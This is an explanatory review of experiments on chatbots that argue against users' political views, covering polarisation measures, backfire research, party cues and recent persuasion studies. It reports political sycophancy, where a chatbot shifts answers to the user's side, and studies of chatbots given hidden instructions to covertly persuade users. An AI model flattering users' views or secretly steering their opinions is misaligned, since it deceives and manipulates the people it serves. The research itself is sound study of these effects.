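# Chatbots that argue against users' political views: effects on polarisation and the role of party cues

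## Kinds of polarisation and how experiments measure a change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. A chatbot's operator can add hidden instructions about how it should behave, including an instruction to argue against the user's political views. Since 2024 researchers have run experiments to see what happens when a chatbot does this, many of them with American supporters of the Democratic Party, on the left, and the Republican Party, on the right. The main question is whether such arguments bring the two camps closer together or drive them further apart. The arguments may also matter less than the party the chatbot seems to belong to.

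A party cue is information about which party a speaker or position belongs to, as distinct from the reasons given. "Mirroring partisan cues" can mean that users follow or resist a chatbot according to which side it seems to be on, whatever its reasons. It can also mean that the chatbot picks up the user's party or opinions from the conversation and moves its answers to that side, which researchers call political sycophancy. A user of such a chatbot never meets a counterargument, meaning an argument against the position he or she already held.

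Party cues and reasons can push people in different directions. Coppock (2021) notes in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican support for it usually rises and Democratic support falls. An argument for the same bill tends to raise support a little in both parties. Most real messages contain both cues and reasons, so an experiment has to vary the party label and the position separately to separate their effects. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* by assigning a chatbot either party label and either side of an issue, in all four combinations. To study sycophancy, researchers instead need to look at how chatbots reply to people who reveal their politics.

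### Three measures of polarisation

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of "polarisation", all concerning how opinions spread out along a scale, and describe their list as only a starting point. Research on chatbots and partisans mainly measures people's opinions, their feelings, and their beliefs about other people's opinions.

*Issue polarisation* is about people's own positions on a policy. For a single person on a 0–100 scale, it is the distance from the midpoint:

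issue polarisation (one person) = |own position − 50|

For two parties, it is the gap between their averages, which Bramson and colleagues call group divergence:

issue polarisation (two parties) = |average position of Democrats − average position of Republicans|

The two versions can give different results. If every Democrat and every Republican scored 90, the gap would be zero, but each person would still be 40 points from the middle. The gap also doesn't measure overlap, since two parties can have distant averages while many of their supporters hold the same views.

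Kim and colleagues use a variant of the one-person measure, which they call "attitude polarisation". It measures how far participants move away from the midpoint in the direction of their initial view. Someone who goes from 60 to 30 therefore scores as 30 points less polarised, despite ending up further from the midpoint. This makes the variant better suited to studying whether people harden their original views than whether they become more moderate.

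*Affective polarisation* is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with the "feeling thermometer" from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Respondents rate each party from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold.

affective polarisation = warmth towards own party − warmth towards the other party

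Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) report in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* that the American average on this measure rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. Over the long run, it rose because people felt colder towards the other party, not because they came to like their own party more. Iyengar and colleagues treat affective polarisation as largely distinct from disagreement over policy, and point out that in some settings it can grow while policy differences shrink. An experiment that measures only opinions therefore cannot show how feelings changed.

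Thermometer ratings depend on how the survey is conducted and what people have in mind when they answer. In live interviews, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), from the political science site Good Authority. People who filled in the survey by themselves gave ratings 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because no interviewer was listening. A low rating need not mean hatred, and people who rate "the Republican Party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than their neighbours. But partisan bias also appears in behaviour. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about 80% of each party's supporters picked the applicant from their own party.

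*Perceived issue polarisation* is about what people believe of others. A participant estimates where the supporters of each party stand on an issue, and the measure is the distance between the two guesses:

perceived issue polarisation = |believed position of own party's supporters − believed position of the other party's supporters|

*Perceiving political polarization in the United States* (2015), an analysis of more than 30 years of national survey data, found that Americans consistently overestimate how far apart Democrats and Republicans are. A conversation could therefore correct a person's estimate of the gap, say from 80 to the true figure of 60, without changing anyone's view of the policy.

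Results are easy to misread when terms are used inconsistently. For example, Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that certain conversations reduced affective polarisation and "issue polarization". The "issue polarization" that fell was the perceived gap. They found no effect on how extreme participants' own positions were.

### Why persuasion and depolarisation are different results

In an invented example, answers to a policy question run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the position furthest to the left. Democrats average 80 and Republicans 20, so the gap is 60. If a chatbot talks to everyone and each party's average moves by 4 points, the effect on the gap depends on the direction in which each party moves.

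| What happens | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 80 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Each side hears counterarguments and moves towards the other | 76 | 24 | 52 | 26 |
| Both sides hear the same left-leaning argument and accept it | 84 | 24 | 60 | 30 |
| Each side hears counterarguments and moves away from them | 84 | 16 | 68 | 34 |

The change in the gap is the Democrats' shift minus the Republicans' shift, counting movement to the left as positive. If a left-leaning argument moves both parties 4 points to the left, the change is 4 − 4 = 0, so the argument has persuaded both parties but left them as far apart as before. Persuasion narrows the gap only when the two sides move towards each other, or when the side further from the argument moves more. Backfire is movement away from the argument, which leaves people more extreme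 than they would have been without it. Psychologists and political scientists have argued for decades about how often it occurs.

An experiment that Coppock describes shows that the gap between parties can widen even when both accept an argument. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly chose some participants to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then asked everyone for their view of the tax on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, readers were more favourable than non-readers by 1.13 points if they were Republicans and by 0.54 if they were Democrats. There was no backfire, but Republicans liked the idea more to begin with, so the distance between the parties grew by about 0.6 points. Among 518 policy professionals, the corresponding shifts were 0.52 and 0.29, a difference too small,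 given the sampling error, to show any widening.

Coppock interprets these results as the two parties moving in parallel, with minor differences in size. This is a fair answer to whether people resist arguments from the other side, but it is less reassuring for anyone hoping that arguments will bring the parties together. The article also identified its author as a Republican. Coppock thinks most of the article's effect came from its argument, but the design cannot rule out that the party label caused some of the extra movement among Republicans.

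Party cues also make the last row of the table harder to interpret. If a chatbot that seems Democratic takes the left-leaning position and people respond only to the party label, Democrats might move towards that position, to 84, and Republicans away from it, to 16. The gap would then be 68, the same as if both sides had heard counterarguments and hardened their views, so we can't tell the cause from the gap alone.

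A fall in affective polarisation can be ambiguous, because the measure is the difference between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party. Suppose a woman rates her own party at 80 and the other at 30, a difference of 50. If she rates the other party at 40 after a conversation, the difference falls to 40. It also falls to 40 if she instead lowers her own party to 70, although she feels no warmer towards her opponents.

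Affective polarisation can fall because people feel cooler towards their own party or warmer towards the other. Iyengar and colleagues note that it fell in the United States between 2012 and 2016 because people felt less warmth towards their own party. Kim and colleagues found that people also cooled towards their own party after talking with a chatbot from that party that disagreed with them. When the chatbot was from the other party and agreed with them, the change was mainly greater warmth towards the other party. Someone who wants less hostility between the parties would value this second result much more, so studies need to report people's ratings of each party separately.

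### How the experiments isolate an effect

Researchers use *random assignment* to decide who talks to which chatbot, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, party, prior opinions and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the chatbot is the likely cause. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, since a news story could have changed everyone's opinions in the meantime.

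Some studies sort participants into similar blocks before random assignment to make the groups more alike. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, put 3,160 people into 158 blocks of 20 with similar prior opinions, usage habits and trust in the chatbot, then randomly assigned people within each block. Their topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of that policy whenever a conversation provided an opportunity.

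*Preregistration* means publishing the plan of analysis before seeing the results. It stops researchers from trying many comparisons and presenting a favourable one as though they had predicted it. Plans do change, and a careful paper lists the changes. Velez and colleagues list six. For example, they had planned a second final survey four weeks after the first, which would have helped show whether the effects last, but dropped it because the first effect was so small. Kim and colleagues also preregistered their experiment, but they label as exploratory their direct test comparing conversations that defy party expectations with those that confirm them. An exploratory result is a better reason to run another study than to believe the claim.

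Every effect is a difference from something, so the *comparison group* decides what the number means. There are several common choices:

- No conversation at all. In the flat-tax experiment the comparison group read nothing. This captures the whole effect of the treatment, but people who chat with a political bot may guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want, a problem known as a demand effect.
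- A conversation about something else. After the eight weeks, Velez and colleagues had some participants chat about their impressions of autumn while others heard arguments about basic income. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the difference comes from what it talked about.
- An ordinary chatbot without the hidden instructions. This is the natural comparison for a company that quietly alters its product.
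- A chatbot that agrees. Kim and colleagues compare their other conditions with a chatbot from the participant's own party that shares the participant's view, on the grounds that most political talk is of this kind.

Comparisons with an agreeing chatbot need the most careful interpretation. If people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot end up less polarised than people who talked to an agreeing one, the disagreement may have reduced polarisation in the first group, or the agreement may have increased it in the second. The difference between the groups could be the same in either case.

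*Follow-up surveys* ask the same questions again later to see whether a change lasted. In the flat-tax experiment, Republicans in the online sample kept 80% of the original effect after ten days and Democrats kept 58%, while the policy professionals kept less than half. Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and presented the second survey as an unrelated study, which makes it harder for participants to repeat an answer they think somebody wants. Of the 1,983 people who took part, 1,627 came back. The dropout rate was similar in every group, so it does little to bias the results. If the people who left had been the ones the chatbot annoyed, the results would have looked better than they should.

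Researchers often report results in *standard deviations* (SD) so that they can compare studies that use different scales, such as a 5-point and a 100-point scale. The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are, and the effect in SD is the difference between the groups divided by that spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 4 points is 0.16 SD. On a more divisive issue with a standard deviation of 32, the same shift is 0.125 SD. An effect can therefore look smaller only because people disagreed more at the start, so it helps to report raw points too. In the study by Velez and colleagues, an effect of 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation was about half a point on a 5-point scale, and the 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert argument was about a twentieth of a point.

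Estimates come with a margin of error, usually a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect if the study were repeated many times. A result is "statistically significant" when an effect at least that large would rarely appear by chance if the true effect were zero. With enough participants, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant. The 0.034 SD effect, for example, passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had registered.

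In a realistic study, many people never receive the treatment meant for them. Four in ten of those assigned to the covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including these people, and everyone in the comparison group. Leaving them out would undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from those who ask it for recipes.

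Velez and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the effect on the people actually reached. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of participants who heard it argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points, so they divided the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51, which gives 0.068 SD with unrounded numbers. This assumes that assignment to the persuasive chatbot had no effect on people who never heard its argument. The 0.034 figure is the better guide to what a company would achieve across all its users, and 0.068 to the argument's effect on people who heard it.

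## 1979 to 2024: whether opposing arguments make partisans dig in

For decades, many psychologists and political scientists expected that arguing with committed partisans would make them more extreme. They attributed this to *motivated reasoning*, in which people want accurate beliefs but also want to keep the ones they have, so they accept evidence they like with little scrutiny and look for faults in the rest. Later, larger experiments found that people usually move a little towards the opposing view. The exceptions matter for chatbots because a chatbot's operator controls both its arguments and its tone.

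### Where the expectation came from

The classic study is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw each study's result, then its method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well done and how convincing each study was on scales from −8 to 8, and reported how their own views had changed.

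In 1979, Lord and colleagues had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents favoured the anti-deterrence study by 1.8 points. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence can move opposing groups further apart.

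However, people sometimes misjudge how their opinions have changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again saw polarisation in the changes that people reported on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no repeat of the 1979 study that compared people's answers before and after seeing the evidence has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, add that some apparent polarisation is only neutral people settling on a moderate position. They found that mixed evidence infrequently moves people from a moderate position to an extreme one.

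Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier researchers had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone. They used arguments from real interest groups and party platforms, and tested 262 students at Stony Brook University in two studies of gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, knowing only which group each came from. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to be even-handed.

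The students who knew most about politics took 70 to 75% of their chosen arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable students and those with strong feelings also spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second study to write down their thoughts, almost all the comments on opposing arguments were attempts to refute them.

To see whether attitudes had hardened, Taber and Lodge measured them with six questions before and after each task, on a combined scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and fitted a line:

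attitude after = a + b × attitude before + error

If b is above 1, differences between people have grown. Among students who rated arguments about affirmative action, b was 1.268 for the most knowledgeable third, so two of them who began 0.40 apart would on average end about 0.51 apart. For the third with the strongest feelings, b was 1.297. For the third with the weakest, it was 1.024, which is too close to 1 to count as a change.

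This is better evidence than reported change, but it doesn't show that counterarguments backfire. Every student saw arguments from both sides, or could choose to. They might have become more extreme because they readily accepted the friendly arguments, while the hostile ones had no effect. A person who hears only counterarguments has no friendly arguments to accept.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported a more direct kind of backfire, in response to factual corrections. In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, participants read realistic news reports containing a misleading political claim, and a random half of the reports also included a correction. One claim was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more than conservatives who did not. In a later experiment about Iraq,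 however, Nyhan and Reifler found backfire only among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important issue. They looked at that subgroup after seeing the data, which makes a chance result more likely.

### Larger tests rarely find backfire

Guess and Coppock repeated the capital punishment study online in 2014, using the original format and questions. The 118 people who read one study on each side responded much like the Stanford students. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against. Guess and Coppock had reproduced the original result, but they think Lord and colleagues misread it. Everyone in 1979 had read the same mixture of studies, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have thought without it.

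Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Each study against deterrence lowered belief that capital punishment reduces crime by 0.18 points among liberals and 0.50 among conservatives, on a 7-point scale. Support for capital punishment moved less, by 0.26 points among conservatives and by an amount indistinguishable from zero among liberals. Neither group's views shifted in the opposite direction from the evidence. People can evidently call a study poor and still learn from it, so criticism of an argument is weak evidence that it failed to persuade.

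They found the same pattern with videos about the federal minimum wage, which was then $7.25 an hour. The table gives the estimated change in the hourly minimum wage people wanted, after adjusting for their earlier answers and background.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for a higher minimum wage | +$1.51 | +$0.80 |
| Arguments against | −$1.38 | −$1.05 |

A third experiment, on gun control, produced one hint of backfire. People who thought the issue unimportant became slightly more supportive of gun control after reading evidence against it, whereas Taber and Lodge would expect backfire among people who cared about the issue. The result disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

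Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) was the largest attempt to reproduce backfire from factual corrections. They tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants, choosing claims that partisans care about, and could not reproduce it. Corrections made people's beliefs more accurate. This challenges Nyhan and Reifler's backfire finding, but correcting a factual belief need not change anyone's opinion of a policy. The broadest evidence on policy opinions comes from Coppock's wider collection of survey experiments, which found the same parallel movement as the flat-tax study.

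According to a review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), backfire may be hard to produce in whole groups, may depend heavily on the particular person, claim or situation, or may not exist. Most of the experiments were also short. Participants read something a researcher had chosen and answered questions soon afterwards, which is not much like how people encounter politics outside a survey.

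The strongest contrary result comes from a field experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group money to follow an automated account for a month that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this shift was small enough to be due to chance.

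The experiment gives good evidence of backfire among Republicans and almost none among Democrats. It doesn't establish that Republicans are more prone to backfire, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another can be close in size. It also doesn't isolate the effect of arguments. The posts came from recognisable figures on the other side, so they carried party cues as well as reasons, and many political posts are slogans or attacks. Participants may have reacted more to who was speaking, or how, than to arguments about policy.

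### Whether party outweighs reasons

Some researchers doubt that arguments matter much. They think people learn their party's position and adopt it regardless. In the best-known test of this idea, *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and showed them a made-up newspaper report about a new welfare programme.

Half the students read about a generous programme, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and included full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The others read about a strict one, which paid $250 and offered few other benefits. Cohen also randomly varied which party endorsed the programme. Students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, or the reverse, along with a quote from a politician in each party. They then rated the programme from 1 (extremely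 opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students and programme | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous programme | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, strict programme | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous programme | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, strict programme | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a strict programme endorsed by Democrats far more than a generous one endorsed by Republicans, and conservatives had the opposite preference. In a follow-up, liberal students rated the programmes without any party endorsement. They gave the generous one 4.75 and the strict one 3.31, so they did care about the content when there was no endorsement.

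The students didn't think they were following their party. They rated the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government as the main influences on their opinion, and the views of Democrats and Republicans as the least important. In a later study with conservative students, those who saw the endorsements reported reading as closely as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details. Cohen's explanation is that an endorsement changes what people take a policy to mean, including the facts they assume about it and the moral values they see in it.

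To Cohen's surprise, students of both ideologies rated a programme more highly when its supporters seemed to be departing from their usual position. With Republican backing, the generous programme averaged 4.94 and the strict one 3.70. He suggested that people may place more trust in speakers who argue against their expected bias, though he hadn't designed the study to test this.

Cohen found large effects, but his conditions favoured party cues. He selected strong partisans and showed them an unfamiliar policy. He expected weaker effects on issues such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake. The endorsements also included quotations from politicians, which contained some arguments. When he removed them in a small extra study, 29 liberal students still rated the generous programme lower if they learned that Democrats opposed it (4.07, compared with 5.20 when no endorsement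 was given).

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that party cues have more influence when the parties seem more divided. They gave participants stronger and weaker arguments about oil drilling and immigration, and described the parties as either close together or far apart. Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, participants followed their own party even if the other side had the stronger argument, and felt more confident in their opinions.

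These experiments show that a party cue can outweigh reasons. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether a cue also stops people from listening to reasons. Across 24 policy issues, they randomly varied whether participants read a persuasive message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position moved opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message worked about as well when the leader disagreed with it as when participants weren't told the leader's position.

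This fits with Cohen's results. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Someone who encounters both ends up 2 points lower, which looks as if loyalty overrode the argument. But without the argument, that person would have been 6 points lower, so the argument had its full effect. Tappin and colleagues found that people combine the two in roughly this way. Their result is also evidence against a simple party explanation of backfire, since people who know that their leader disagrees with an argument still move towards it. It is weaker evidence about arguments that come from the opposing party itself, as in Bail's experiment.

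### Tailored counterarguments and hostile wording

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning could still object that the failed replications used issues most people don't care deeply about, such as the minimum wage. Perhaps people dig in only over issues they do care about. Yamil Velez's essay *The Fairest Test* describes how he set out to meet this objection. He had trained at Stony Brook in Taber and Lodge's tradition, but his own later research on misinformation kept finding that people moved towards the evidence. He wanted to give the theory its best chance, but nobody could write a separate argument by hand for the issue each participant cared about most.

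GPT-3, an early large language model from the company OpenAI, could do so in seconds. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, used it and its successor GPT-3.5 in five experiments. Each began in the same way:

1. The participant named an issue they cared about deeply and wrote a sentence giving their position.
2. The model condensed this into a statement such as "I believe that Congress should address the issue of healthcare costs".
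3. The model wrote arguments about that statement, and random assignment decided what the participant read.
4. The participant answered questions about how strongly they held the position.

In the first experiment, 1,782 people read four single-sentence arguments for their own position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote a response to each one. Velez and Liu asked some people to judge whether each statement was true and others to think about how it fitted their existing beliefs. The second instruction should have encouraged motivated reasoning. Even so, opposing arguments did not strengthen people's agreement with their own position. The only clear change was that certainty fell by 0.88 points out of 100 among people who read mixed arguments with their existing beliefs in mind.

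People did resist opposing arguments as they read them. About 9% of responses to arguments for their own side were dismissive, compared with 25% of responses to opposing arguments. Taber and Lodge had described this behaviour and thought it would harden people's views, but it didn't.

In their second experiment, Velez and Liu checked whether the issues participants had named mattered to them. A week before showing participants any arguments, the researchers asked each person about the issue they had named and about a peripheral one on which they had no strong opinion.

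| | Issue the person cared about | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with own position (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Average certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Had held the position for over four years | 76% | 41% |
| Gave the same strength of agreement a week later | 81% | 44% |

The attitudes were strong by all of these measures. Counterarguments still didn't change how much people agreed with their position, and they made those instructed to be accurate slightly less certain, by 0.17 points on a 9-point scale. People who already give the top answer have no room to register a more extreme view, which could hide a shift in that direction, but this can't explain why certainty fell.

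For the third experiment, Velez and Liu replaced the short statements with a one-paragraph "passionate rebuttal" that disagreed strongly but stayed civil. They recruited 2,000 people and compared those who read a rebuttal with those who read an unrelated, news-like text. The rebuttal lowered participants' agreement with their own position by 0.51 points on the 7-point scale, or 0.26 SD, and left their certainty unchanged. Politically knowledgeable participants softened their views more than others did, whereas Taber and Lodge had found that knowledgeable students were the most likely to harden theirs.

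Velez and Liu then made the arguments hostile by telling the model to write something "emotionally charged" that "directly attacks what the person said". One participant, for example, wanted to move money from defence to fighting pollution. A civil reply said the government's duty was to keep people safe and that it should find a balance. A hostile reply called the idea absurd and reckless, and asked whether the participant would endanger the country for a "misguided environmental agenda".

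Velez and Liu also changed the measures to leave more room at the top of the scale. *Attitude defence* is how willing people are to defend their position in settings such as a public interview. *Attitude extremity* is how much they would sacrifice for it, a measure developed from questions about sacrifices such as losing a friend or going to jail. Among 2,017 people in the fourth experiment, a hostile paragraph raised defence by 0.19 points and extremity by 0.18, both on 7-point scales.

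This was the first time in the series that participants' views had hardened, but both the tone and the measures had changed since the third experiment, so either could have been responsible. The fifth experiment therefore randomly assigned 1,922 people to read a civil paragraph, a hostile one or an unrelated text, and used the same measures for all of them.

| Compared with an unrelated text | Attitude defence | Attitude extremity |
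|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, hostile paragraph | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Experiment 5, hostile paragraph | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Experiment 5, civil paragraph | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Attitudes hardened after a hostile paragraph on both measures in the fourth experiment and on one of the two in the fifth. Civil counterarguments did not reliably harden attitudes on any measure in any experiment, and in several cases softened them.

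The evidence that hostility makes the difference is weaker than this contrast suggests. Velez and Liu compared each kind of paragraph with the unrelated text, not with each other. On extremity the two differ by only 0.11 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so the gap could easily be chance. On defence the gap is larger, at 0.20 points, but it comes from the civil paragraph lowering defence rather than the hostile one raising it. A larger experiment designed to compare the two tones directly would test this better.

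People whose views hardened would give up more for a position, but they had not necessarily moved to a more extreme policy, so we can't tell from these results whether issue polarisation rose. Velez and Liu suggest that people may answer aggression with aggression, and that respectful exchanges may work because people return respect too. Their participants could not reply, since each read a fixed text, and the text did not mention which party its author supported.

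## 2024 to 2026: chatbots that argue the other side shift opinions

From 2024, researchers also let people argue with the model instead of only reading what it wrote. The average shift towards the chatbot's position in these experiments ranged from about 2 to more than 15 points out of 100. The size of the shift depends on the issue, the model, its instructions, and how many participants initially disagreed with the chatbot.

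### How the experiments run

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the basic design well known in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

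Political versions usually go like this:

1. The participant answers one or more questions about a policy, which gives a starting score.
2. Survey software randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive chatbot or to a comparison group, which often chats about something harmless.
3. Hidden instructions tell the persuasive model which position to argue for, and sometimes how. Some researchers also give it the participant's earlier answers, age or party.
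4. The participant and the model exchange messages, typically six or seven times. The model sees the whole conversation at each turn, so it can respond to the participant's latest objection.
5. The participant answers the original questions again.

The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final scores. Researchers usually adjust it for the starting scores, which makes the estimate more precise.

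Studies differ in how the chatbot's position is chosen. In some, the chatbot opposes whatever the participant thinks, so everyone hears counterarguments. Other studies fix the position in advance, so some participants already agree and have little room to move. This can greatly change the result. In one set of British experiments with fixed positions, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed.

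### Four ways of arguing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared several ways of presenting a counterargument. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position in one of four ways:

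- *A general message.* The model wrote what it considered the most persuasive single message on the topic.
- *A tailored message.* The model also received the participant's background and political views, and adapted its single message to them.
- *A direct argument.* The model gave reasons and answered replies over six turns, again knowing the participant's background.
- *A motivational interview.* In this technique from counselling, the model asked questions over six turns to help participants find their own reasons to change. Its instructions told it not to introduce new arguments.

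The comparison groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues expected the general message to work least well and the motivational interview best, because people might respond more to arguments that are tailored to them and that they have to think about.

The persuasive treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation was clearly more effective than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no detectable effect on views of immigration. Participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position the model had argued for rose by a similar amount to the shift in opinions.

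People who moved closer to their opponents on policy did not necessarily think better of them, so a successful argument about policy may not reduce affective polarisation. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. These ratings rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. In those conversations the model often appealed to tolerance of different views, which may be why the ratings rose.

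Argyle and colleagues broke down the shifts by starting opinion, not by party. People with liberal views moved further towards the conservative position on schools than on immigration. GPT-4 may have written better conservative arguments about schools, or these people may have held their views on schools less firmly. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

### Conversation and tailoring in a larger sample

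*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, enough to look for much smaller differences. The experiments used 19 models and covered 707 issue positions, balanced between political sides. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

In this sample, conversation did persuade people more than a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more, an improvement of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the improvement was 52%.

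This seems to contradict Argyle and colleagues, but their sample may have been too small to show the benefit. With just over 300 participants per treatment in each experiment, they could detect differences of about 1.5 points, and a 41% improvement on a 3-point effect is only 1.2 points.

Tailoring arguments to each participant mattered little in either project. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' opinions and backgrounds, and in some versions trained them on it. Tailoring increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on average. Given the sample size, the effect is real, but a campaign would gain more by choosing a better model or better instructions.

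One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions. This suggests that they weren't merely being polite to the chatbot in the final questions.

### Whether both sides move

The strongest test of whether partisans listen came from elections, where a chatbot's position reveals its political side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots promote one candidate or the other to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The American experiment took place two months before the 2024 presidential election and had more than 2,300 participants, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

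The chatbot promoting Kamala Harris, the Democrat, moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters roughly two points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports larger shifts in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, opinions moved by 10 to 14 points. Most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and probably far less about psychedelics policy, which may explain part of the difference.

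The chatbots also persuaded a candidate's opponents more than they mobilised existing supporters, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research. With Rand Paul's flat-tax article, by contrast, the party that already liked the idea moved further. The candidate's strong supporters may have moved less partly because they were already near the top of the scale.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, studied opinion shifts in both directions on policy. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the second, in November 2025, 6,157 participants gave their view, with no neutral option, on either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A chatbot then argued the opposite view to some of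 them, while a comparison group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

The table gives the estimated rise, in percentage points, in the share of participants counted as holding the chatbot's position. It combines both issues.

| Model | Opponents who heard arguments for the policy | Supporters who heard arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
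| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

These figures look much larger than those in other studies partly because they count people who switched sides. A person who moves from slightly against to slightly in favour has made a small change on a five-point scale, but counts here as a complete conversion.

Every model had a larger effect when arguing for the policy, which was the more Democratic position on both issues. This does not show that Republicans are easier to persuade, because Chen and colleagues sorted people by their view of the policy, and opponents and supporters may have differed in many other ways. The models may also argue better for liberal positions, or the arguments on that side may be stronger for these two issues. On average, both groups moved toward the position the chatbot argued for rather than becoming more attached to their own.

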